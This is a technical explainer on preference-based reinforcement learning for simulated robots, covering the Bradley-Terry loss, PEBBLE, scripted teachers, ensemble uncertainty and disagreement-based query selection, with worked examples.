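# Ensemble disagreement for choosing queries and guiding exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning

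## Learning a robot's reward from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, usually a simulated one, when nobody can write a good formula for how well it is doing the task. A person watches pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour and says which clip in each pair is better. A neural network learns from those answers to predict a reward, and the robot learns to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can. Many systems train several of these networks and use their disagreement to choose which clips to show the person and to guide the robot's exploration.

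In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in small time steps. At each step it receives a state, such as the robot's joint angles and speeds, and takes an action, such as a set of motor torques. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The environment returns a number after each action, the reward, and the return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for a little less:

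$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Training changes the policy so that its expected return goes up.

All of this requires a reward function, which is hard to write for many tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear how. A formula that looks sensible can also produce the wrong behavior. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's own reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 answers from a person, they got it to use both. The usual reason for asking people for comparisons instead of scores out of ten is that their comparisons are more consistent. Christiano and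 colleagues found this too, especially on robot tasks.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues built a loop that later systems still use, with changes to its parts:

1. The policy acts, and the system stores the resulting states and actions.
2. The system cuts segments out of this experience and picks pairs of them. A segment is a short stretch of observations and actions, one or two seconds long when played as a clip, and a pair put to the teacher is a query.
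3. The teacher says which segment is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
4. The reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward for each state and action, refits to all the answers so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, and the new behaviour supplies new segments.

The teachers in the 2017 experiments were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a sentence or two about each task and a short guide. For the one-legged Hopper, for example, they were to judge first whether the robot's centre moved to the right, and use height to break ties. They were to judge only what they saw in the clip.

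People have to keep answering queries while the policy trains, because a better policy reaches states that earlier clips didn't show. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the queries at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

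A comparison has to become a training signal for a network that outputs rewards. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\sigma^0, \sigma^1$ for the two segments. The model adds up the predicted rewards over each segment and turns the two sums into a probability:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}.$$

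Only the difference between the sums matters, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model then trains as a classifier would, on the cross-entropy between predictions and answers:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is $(1,0)$ if the teacher preferred $\sigma^0$, $(0,1)$ if the teacher preferred $\sigma^1$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. The data exclude queries that the teacher declined.

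For example, a reward model might predict rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the three steps of segment A, which sum to 2.0, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three steps of segment B, which sum to 1.0. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is then $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) \approx 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the teacher picks A and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the teacher picks B. The slope of the loss with respect to A's summed reward is the predicted probability minus the label (1 for A, 0 for B), so it is −0.27 in the first case and +0.73 in the second. The unexpected answer therefore produces a slope almost three times as steep as the expected one. The slope is the same for each of the segment's three predicted rewards, because the teacher compares whole segments and doesn't rate individual steps. The model therefore needs many overlapping comparisons to learn which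 states led to the teacher's preferences.

The plain formula assigns almost no probability to a wrong answer on an obvious pair, so each such answer incurs a large penalty in training. Because people do make these mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. In the example above, 0.73 becomes about 0.71.

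Comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined. Adding the same constant to every predicted reward does not change the predicted preference probabilities when the segments have equal length, and a teacher who always picks the better segment gives the same answers whether the true rewards are large or small. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned reward as one of a class of reward functions that fit the same answers. Researchers therefore set the scale by hand. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to a constant spread, and Lee and colleagues in PEBBLE limited them to a fixed range with a tanh function.

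### PEBBLE, and what it changed

Refitting the reward model changes the rewards used to train the policy. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it. The latest reward model scores each new batch, so outdated rewards don't build up, but training requires a great deal of experience. An off-policy algorithm needs much less because it stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly, but the buffer fills up with rewards from earlier versions of the reward model.

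PEBBLE is an off-policy version of the loop, with a preliminary phase added. It runs as follows.

**Unsupervised pre-training.** An untrained policy twitches at random, and a person comparing two clips of twitching has little to say. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 steps in which the robot has no task and earns a reward for variety. The aim is to raise the state entropy $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, a measure of how widely the visited states spread. Nobody can compute this directly for a robot with dozens of state variables, so PEBBLE uses a distance as a stand-in:

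$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among all the states in the buffer. A state at distance 2 from that neighbour earns $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and one at distance 0.5 earns −0.69. The robot does best by going where it has rarely been.

Every $K$ steps, training pauses for a feedback session of $M$ queries. The reward model then trains on all the answers collected so far. This model combines the outputs of three networks. On the Walker task, with a budget of 1,400 queries, $K$ was 20,000 steps (about 20 episodes) and $M$ was 140, so ten sessions used up the budget. Each query compared two segments of 50 steps.

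**Relabelling.** After each session, PEBBLE replaces every reward stored in the replay buffer with the new model's prediction, which takes no human time. Suppose an early model gave a forward lunge a reward of 0.6 and the current one gives it 0.1. Without relabelling, the policy would keep learning from the 0.6 for as long as the lunge stayed in the buffer.

**Policy learning.** Between sessions, the robot acts, stores its experience in the buffer and learns from random samples of it using soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The buffer still holds the experience from pre-training, now labelled with task rewards, so the robot can learn from it again.

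To compare the two designs, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method on PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries did as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. The rebuilt method, with up to 2,100 queries, did not match PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods differ in several ways, including how they choose queries, but an ablation on one task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, isolated the effects of relabelling and pre-training. Relabelling alone improved results considerably, and adding pre-training improved them further. Pre-training also helped the rebuilt method on two of the three tasks.

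Much later work builds on this code and method. The related-work survey in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) starts its account of online methods with PEBBLE, then covers successors that change how it picks queries, filters bad answers or treats ties. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses the same loop and adds a method for handling several teachers of unequal reliability.

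### Why queries are scarce

The contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. Each run used 700 human answers on the robot tasks, or about 47 minutes at four seconds each, and 5,500 on the Atari games. Human time across all the experiments ranged from half an hour to five hours per run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the $25 for computing.

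Harder tasks need more queries. For robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE between 2,500 and 50,000 queries. A program answered them; a person taking four seconds per answer would need more than 55 hours to answer 50,000. When the researchers answered queries themselves, they spent at most an hour and chose simpler goals. They used 50 queries to teach a cart to swing up a pole, 50 to teach a backflip, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg.

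Researchers therefore care about feedback efficiency, meaning how well the policy performs for a given number of answered queries. One way to improve it is to choose better queries. The baseline is uniform sampling, which picks pairs of segments from the replay buffer with equal probability. Uniform sampling needs no extra networks and no scoring of candidates, so a more complex scheme has to outperform it by enough to justify adding both.

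### Two kinds of uncertainty

Most of the cleverer schemes pick pairs whose answer is uncertain, and an answer can be uncertain in two ways. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate both in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The result of a coin toss has aleatoric uncertainty, because it is random and no further information helps predict it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who speaks no Swahili may feel just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary settles it.

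A reward model can predict 0.5 for a pair of clips for two reasons. The clips may be about equally good, in which case the teacher's answer is close to random and more answers won't make it more predictable. Or the model may have no training data on what the clips show, in which case a single query could improve it a lot. Queries should go to pairs of the second kind, but a prediction of 0.5 doesn't show which kind a pair is.

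*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that more data removes epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from the right place, a condition the textbook definition leaves out. In Young's example, a hidden bit determines the label at one location, but every training example comes from another location, where the labels are coin flips. No amount of this training data reveals the bit, though a single observation at the first location would. Similarly, if a robot has only ever crawled, the reward model cannot learn how much a person would like to see it walk, however many clips of crawling that person compares. Choosing well among stored clips cannot help, so the robot has to produce different behaviour, which is the argument for exploration bonuses.

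### Tasks and simulated teachers

Nearly all the evidence on query selection comes from two sets of simulated tasks. One of them, the DeepMind Control Suite, has simple bodies and standardised rewards. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 (*dm_control*, 2020), and an evaluation episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. Three of the suite's bodies recur in this literature. Cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, and its reward rises with forward speed up to 10 metres per second. Walker also moves in a plane, but it has to keep its torso upright as well as move. Quadruped has four legs, 12 motors and 56 state variables, and is by far the hardest of the three to learn from few queries.

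Meta-World consists of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and researchers measure performance by the share of attempts that succeed. Its reward functions have changed over the years. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older version's reward reached about 1,200 per step on one task, while the newer version's stops at 10, and that results under the two are not comparable. The change also affects preference learning because the simulated teacher bases its preferences on the reward function.

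That teacher is a program, often called a scripted teacher. It sees the true reward, which the agent does not, and answers each query from it. This makes experiments fast and gives the researcher a true return to measure. In its simplest form it is also never wrong, which no person is. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a benchmark around six scripted teachers with different failings. Their answers come from a modified Bradley-Terry model over true rewards $r$:

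$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\big)}.$$

$H$ is the segment length, $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment, and $\gamma$ here sets how fast the teacher forgets the start of a segment.

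| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with more true reward | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with the probability above | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Gives the oracle's answer, flipped one time in ten | error rate 0.1 |
| Skipping | Declines if neither segment earns enough | threshold on the better sum |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two sums are close | threshold on the difference |
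| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

The stochastic teacher errs more often when two segments have similar total rewards. On a Control Suite task with 50-step segments, if the rewards differ by an average of 0.02 per step, the totals differ by 1 and the teacher picks the worse segment 27% of the time. If they differ by 0.1 per step, it does so less than 1% of the time. The mistaken teacher is wrong on 10% of pairs, however large the difference in reward. The myopic teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment about 65% of the total weight.

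The thresholds for skipping and for ties both equal $\frac{H}{T} R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$, where $H$ is the segment length, $T$ is the episode length and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. If the average return is 600 over 1,000-step episodes, an average 50-step segment has a total reward of 30, so the threshold is 3. The equal teacher calls a tie whenever the total rewards of two segments differ by less than 3.

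B-Pref uses four tasks: Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk from the Control Suite, and Button Press and Sweep Into from Meta-World. It scores the first two by normalised return, which is the average return of the preference-trained agent divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. If the two agents average 720 and 900, the score is 0.8. The Meta-World tasks use the success rate. Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean over ten runs, which averages the middle half so that one lucky or failed run has little effect on the result. In their tests, wrong answers hurt performance most. PEBBLE and the on-policy method both coped fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On Quadruped, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, which must name a winner even when the clips are almost equally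 good.

Most robotics studies don't test how well scripted teachers stand in for people, because they use the true reward throughout to save money, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out. In direct comparisons, human teachers usually do somewhat worse. In the 2017 robot experiments, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged task called Ant, where people did better, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, the average score was 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human ones. Scores on the arm tasks hardly changed, while the score on one walking dataset fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

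## How an ensemble of reward models expresses uncertainty

When a single reward model predicts 0.5 for a pair of clips, the clips may be equally good or just unfamiliar to the model. Several models trained on the same answers can help tell these cases apart. Suppose three of them predict 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 for one pair, and 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 for another. Both averages are 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. The first pair is probably a close call between familiar behaviours. The models disagree sharply about the second, so the teacher's answer will strongly contradict at least one of them.

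### Why the models differ

A reward model has far more weights than answers to fit. PEBBLE's networks have three hidden layers of 256 units, or about 150,000 weights on Quadruped, and its locomotion experiments used 1,400 answers. Many settings of the weights fit those answers equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Fitting the answers keeps the predictions of an ensemble's networks close together on behaviour like that in the queries, but not on other behaviour. If a robot has only ever crawled, three networks may all rank fast crawling above slow crawling but predict rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4 for standing up.

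Bayesian statistics has an exact way of keeping track of every reward function that remains plausible. It gives each setting of the weights $\theta$ a probability in light of the answers $D$,

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta),$$

where $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answers and the prior, $p(\theta)$, is the plausibility of $\theta$ before any answers arrive. The result is the posterior distribution, and the prediction $y$ for a new query $Q$ is an average over it. For a neural network that average is far too expensive to compute exactly, so an ensemble of $M$ networks stands in for it:

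$$p(y \mid Q, D) = \int p(y \mid Q, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid Q, \theta_m).$$

Using an ensemble's spread to measure uncertainty treats the networks as random draws from the posterior, but they are only roughly that. Training optimises the weights to fit the data instead of sampling them in proportion to their probability, and the random initialisation implicitly sets the prior. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) attribute the popularity of ensembles to their simplicity and note that Bayesian principles don't strictly motivate them. The networks also share an architecture and most of their data, so they can all make the same mistake, and the spread can be small even when the reward is wrong.

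### Two ways to build the ensemble

Christiano and colleagues made their three predictors differ by training each on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement from the original set of answers and is the same size as that set. Any one answer is left out of a given sample with probability $(1-1/n)^n \approx 1/e \approx 0.37$. With 700 answers, a sample contains about 440 distinct ones. About 177 answers appear in all three samples, and about 35 appear in none.

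They also held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data for each predictor as a validation set. To limit overfitting, they adjusted the penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They normalised each predictor separately and then averaged the results.

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler recipe used by both PEBBLE and RUNE, an exploration method built on PEBBLE. Three networks start from different random weights and train on the same answers, but in different random batches. A tanh function keeps each output between −1 and 1. The policy learns from a reward equal to the mean of the three outputs.

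The second recipe trains every network on every answer, which matters when answers are scarce. It relies on random starting weights to make the networks differ, which seems to be enough for small networks. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that different random seeds alone produced a diverse set of reward functions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to the more confident members of the ensemble, to cope with answers from many unreliable annotators. Each network first turns a state and action into a Gaussian distribution. A network with little information about an input tends to produce a fixed reference Gaussian, so the method uses the distance from that reference to measure confidence. Three networks with distances of 2, 1 and 1 get weights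 of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), which trains drones, uses the ensemble's spread in the training loss. It models each step's reward as a draw from a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and spread. It also tests each member on the newest answers before retraining, as part of a scheme for resetting members.

### Dropout as a cheaper substitute

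Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, usually to prevent overfitting, and Christiano and colleagues used it for that purpose on some tasks. If the random switching continues after training, the network gives a slightly different prediction each time it processes the same clip. The spread of those predictions can replace the spread across an ensemble, and this requires training only one network.

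Shin and colleagues compared an ensemble of seven separate networks with 30 passes through one network that had dropout in its last layer. Their agents learned from fixed datasets of recorded behavior, and each method chose queries based on disagreement among its own predictions. The ensemble led to higher returns on 13 of 16 datasets with one policy-learning algorithm, but dropout did better overall with another. The results are averages of three runs, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

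The reward models were almost equally accurate. On six tasks, the share of held-out pairs they ranked correctly after ten rounds of queries differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. The gaps in return may therefore come more from how each algorithm used the rewards than from the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Zhou and Biyik also cite a separate objection to dropout from earlier work, that its random passes approximate the posterior poorly.

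### What comparisons leave undetermined

Some of the spread in an ensemble's rewards has nothing to do with missing knowledge about the task. It comes from the constant and the scale that comparisons leave open. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the summed predicted rewards of two segments, each $H$ steps long, and let $\Delta = S_1 - S_0$, the only quantity that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Adding a constant $c$ to every predicted reward raises both sums by $Hc$, so the constant cancels:

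$$\Delta' = (S_1 + Hc) - (S_0 + Hc) = \Delta.$$

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the constant $c$, however many are answered. Comparing segments of different lengths $H_0$ and $H_1$ would help, because the constant would change the difference between their summed rewards by $c(H_1 - H_0)$.

Scaling the rewards does change the probabilities, because multiplying every reward by $\alpha$ turns $\Delta$ into $\alpha\Delta$. But if the teacher never errs and the model already ranks every pair correctly, scaling the rewards up always lowers the loss, which therefore has no minimum at any finite scale. For a pair with $\Delta = 1$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$. Doubling all the rewards reduces it to 0.13, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 0.007. The final scale depends on the weight penalty, the number of training steps or a bound such as tanh.

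Noisy answers fix the scale of the reward. If the teacher picks the better segment 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model also predicts 0.73, which requires a reward difference of 1. An oracle teacher always picks the better segment, so its answers lack this information. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the same loss of information in human data, where preferences held with 51% and 99% confidence become the same label and the model's calibration suffers.

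Networks can therefore disagree about rewards while agreeing on every preference. Suppose three networks assign a good stride rewards of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 per step, and a stumble 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5. Each network's reward is 0.2 higher for the stride, so all three predict that a 50-step segment of good strides earns 10 more than one of stumbles. Yet the sample standard deviation of the stride's reward across the networks is 0.4, twice the difference between a stride and a stumble.

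Normalising each network to zero mean before comparing them solves this, but tanh doesn't, because all six values already lie within its range. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, calls this kind of centring crucial and often overlooked. Its ensembles train with a penalty on $(\hat r(y^+) + \hat r(y^-))^2$, where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected texts. The penalty pulls the rewards towards zero. Without it, arbitrary constants can inflate the standard deviation.

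Measuring the spread in predicted preferences is safer because the constant cancels when two segments are compared. Differences in scale can still create some spread. For example, if three networks estimate reward differences of 0.5, 1 and 3 between two segments, they predict preference probabilities of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.95, although all three favour the same segment. Query selection normally uses the spread in preferences. Exploration bonuses such as RUNE's use the spread in the rewards themselves, so differences in the constant and scale affect them more.

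### An early test on language models

The spread helps in choosing queries only if it is larger where the model is more wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on reward models trained on people's comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Each ensemble member began as a copy of the same pre-trained language model with 417 million parameters. Gleave and Irving replaced each copy's final layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, then trained the whole network on the comparisons. To make the members differ more, they flipped a coin to give each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 in each member's training, so each member learned from about half the data.

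In the first experiment, the system chose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 that people had already answered. For each choice, it drew 16 at random and revealed the answer to the one on which the ensemble members' predicted preferences varied most. Over five runs, the resulting models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

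One possible reason was that the spread was a poor guide to error. Another was that the comparisons were all about equally informative, so no method could have beaten random choice by much. To tell these explanations apart, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human answers and used it as an artificial teacher. It generated new answers from its own predicted probabilities, so they knew the true probability of every answer. They then trained ensembles on part of this data and measured each prediction's error by its KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the true probabilities.

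The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached its maximum of 0.36 with 42. A value of 1 would mean that sorting comparisons by spread also sorts them by error, and 0 would mean the two are unrelated. At 0.36, the spread explains about 13% of the variation in error. Drawing different data for each member raised the correlation slightly, but the difference was not significant.

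The models' overall probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated. When a model gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it roughly 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still give little indication of which individual predictions are wrong, because calibration is an average over many comparisons and includes the randomness in people's answers.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members tended to make the same mistakes because they shared pre-training. All the members started from identical weights except in the final layer, and fine-tuning kept them close to that start. Gleave and Irving recommended pre-training several models separately but did not try it. They also cautioned that they had studied only one task, on which choosing queries at random might be unusually effective.

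*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shows that shared pre-training does not remove disagreement altogether. It trained several reward outputs on top of one shared language model and found that they disagreed on the same pairs across four benchmark datasets. But the problem in the 2022 experiments was that the members' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors.

### Reward models trained from scratch

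Robot reward models are usually trained from scratch, with every weight in every member starting at random, so the members can differ more on unfamiliar behaviour than members that share a pre-trained network. If Gleave and Irving's explanation is right, the spread of a robot ensemble should predict error better than the spread they measured. It could still predict error poorly, since the members share an architecture and learn from the same few answers.

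Zhou and Biyik provide the closest recent test. They trained small reward networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on 60 answers per task. The 12 tasks used recorded data from simulated running robots, a robot hand and mazes, and a noisy scripted teacher answered the queries. They compared a five-member ensemble with dropout and with three methods that are more explicitly Bayesian. One of the three is their own method, which uses an extended Kalman filter to update a Gaussian distribution over possible networks after each answer. To keep the computation manageable, the filter works with 200 combined directions of change in the weights instead of every weight.

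The study measured calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence and 70 are correct, that group's gap is 0.10. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The filter had the lowest calibration error, while the ensemble that chose its own queries had the lowest Brier score, with the filter second. A plain ensemble therefore performed well compared with more elaborate methods, though this part of the study covered one task and three runs.

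Both measures assess the averaged prediction, as Gleave and Irving's calibration check did, and do not separately assess the spread of the members' predictions. Gleave and Irving's test with an artificial teacher would be easy to repeat on robot tasks, because the probability of each answer from a stochastic scripted teacher is already known.

Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the learned rewards, and the policies performed similarly across all the methods. This is weak evidence that the quality of the uncertainty estimates matters little for the final policy, because the policies were trained on recorded data. Shin and colleagues found that on many datasets from the same benchmark, replacing the true reward with zero or a constant hardly hurt the policy.

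*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) checked uncertainty against actual failures, though for robot policies rather than rewards. It compared two separately trained copies of a 550-million-parameter policy with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of a single trained network, here only those of the last layer. The two copies' uncertainty correlated much better with the robot's success rate, and they took less time to train. This supports the idea that separately trained networks differ in more informative ways than slightly altered versions of one network.

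For language reward models, the choice of uncertainty method seems to matter less than the choice of underlying model. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with dropout and a Bayesian last layer. No method was consistently best, and the size and initialisation of the underlying model had the largest effects. In the calibration comparison, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1, and their upper and lower bounds on the predicted preferences had errors below 0.01. The low bound errors are less impressive than they look, because the measure penalises bounds only for excluding the truth, so very wide bounds would score perfectly. For this reason, the study's overall ranking also rewards predictions that are both confident and correct.

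### How many members, and at what cost

Three networks give a very rough estimate of spread. If the members' predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation calculated from three of them would typically be off by about 46% of its true value, compared with about 28% for seven members and 11% for 42. Query selection picks the pairs with the highest spread from a long list of candidates, so some pairs will rank near the top only because the three networks' predictions happened to differ widely.

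Larger ensembles have brought only modest gains. Going from 3 members to 42 raised the correlation Gleave and Irving measured by only 0.11, and they extrapolated that an adequate estimate might take thousands of members. On a one-legged hopping task, Shin and colleagues measured average returns of 1,025, 1,116 and 1,100 with 3, 7 and 14 networks, and the largest ensemble took much longer to train. Liang and colleagues saw little difference between 3, 5 and 7 networks on a door-opening task. Adding members reduces sampling error but can't correct mistakes that all members share.

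The computing resources an ensemble needs depend mainly on the size of its networks and how often they are retrained. Three copies of a 150,000-weight network need few resources, but three copies of a large language model need many, so language systems often share one network and add several small outputs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, all the reward outputs together have 20,480 trainable parameters, and the ensemble takes up about as much disk space as a single model. The drawback is that the ensemble members share a starting point, which Gleave and Irving blamed for their result.

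Retraining after every answer is slow even for small networks. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the ensemble took about five times as long to train as the Kalman filter, because each member went back over all the earlier answers while the filter processed only the newest. In a study with six people, Shin and colleagues' ensemble could not update fast enough between live queries, so they collected 100 answers from each person in advance and let the system choose among those. PEBBLE avoids most of this delay by retraining its networks only once per feedback session.

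## Scoring candidate pairs by disagreement, entropy and information gain

A replay buffer of 100,000 steps contains about five billion possible pairs of segments, and PEBBLE selects about 140 of them for the teacher to compare in a feedback session on Walker. It therefore needs a score that estimates, before the teacher answers, how much each answer would help. Common scores are short formulas over the ensemble's predictions, used in place of a better quantity that would take far too much computation.

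### The expected value of information

The point of a query is to end up with a better policy. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues therefore name the expected value of information as the ideal criterion: how much the agent improves when it trains on the reward model that results from the answer. Let $D$ be the answers so far, $q$ a candidate pair, $y$ the teacher's answer and $J_r(\pi)$ the return of policy $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward. Then

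$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, D)\, V\big(D \cup \{(q,y)\}\big) - V(D), \qquad V(D) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\big[J_r(\pi)\big].$$

Suppose the teacher cares mostly about speed with probability 0.6 and mostly about smooth movement with probability 0.4. A fast policy would have a return of 800 if speed matters and 300 if smoothness does, so its expected return is 600. A smooth policy would have returns of 500 and 600 in the same two cases, so its expected return is 540. Without a query, the robot should choose the fast policy. If a query revealed what the teacher wants, the robot could choose the better policy in either case, and its expected return would rise to $0.6 \times 800 + 0.4 \times 600 = 720$, so the query is worth 120. If the fast policy were better in both cases, the same query would be worth nothing, although its answer would be just as uncertain.

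For a real robot, this calculation would require retraining the reward model for every candidate pair and every possible answer, training a new policy each time, and averaging over all the trajectories that policy might produce. A feedback session with 140 queries, ten candidate pairs per query and two possible answers per pair would need 2,800 full training runs.

### Early approximations

The idea of using disagreement comes from work on classifiers. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained several learners on the same data, then queried the input they disagreed on most. One of their two toy problems was the high-low game, in which the learner locates a hidden number from answers of "higher" or "lower". Two learners that fit all the answers so far can disagree only about numbers between their guesses, so a query they disagree on always falls within the range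 still possible. The best strategy halves that range each time, leaving about a thousandth of the original range after ten questions. Ten random questions leave about a sixth on average, because most fall where the answer is already known.

Seung and colleagues found that the committee's error shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, but only as an inverse power with random inputs. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved the exponential rate in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* for a committee of two, if the information gained per query stays above a positive minimum. Their committee filters a random stream of inputs, much as later systems filter random pairs from a buffer.

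For robots, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to stay closer to the value of information. Their expert compares each new demonstration with the best one so far. They describe a trajectory by a vector $\mathbf{u}$, the share of time it spends in each of a set of sensor and motor states, and assume that its value is a weighted sum $\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u} \rangle$. Many weight vectors $\mathbf{w}$ fit the expert's answers. The expected utility of selection averages over this set $W$ the value of whichever trajectory wins the comparison:

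$$\text{EUS}(\mathbf{u}_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \in W}\big[\max(\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u}_{\text{new}} \rangle, \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u}_{\text{best}} \rangle)\big].$$

Suppose there are three plausible weight vectors, and the best trajectory so far is worth 5 under each. If a new trajectory is worth 2, 6 and 10, the better of the two trajectories is worth 5, 6 and 10, an average of 7. If the new trajectory is instead worth 4, 5.5 and 6, the average is only 5.5. In both cases, the new trajectory is worth more under two of the three weight vectors, so counting votes gives both comparisons the same score. Expected utility of selection is higher for the first new trajectory because it might be very good.

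Averaging over all weight vectors is intractable in many dimensions, so APRIL uses two shortcuts. It divides the set into the vectors that favour the new trajectory and those that favour the old one, and represents each part by a single vector, found with a support vector machine. It then estimates how probable each part is from how well that vector fits. In an artificial test with 1,000 candidates and between 10 and 100 dimensions, the approximation worked well but got worse as the dimension rose, until random selection did about as well. On two small control problems, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that started from an expert demonstration. Those experiments had no random-query baseline, so they don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

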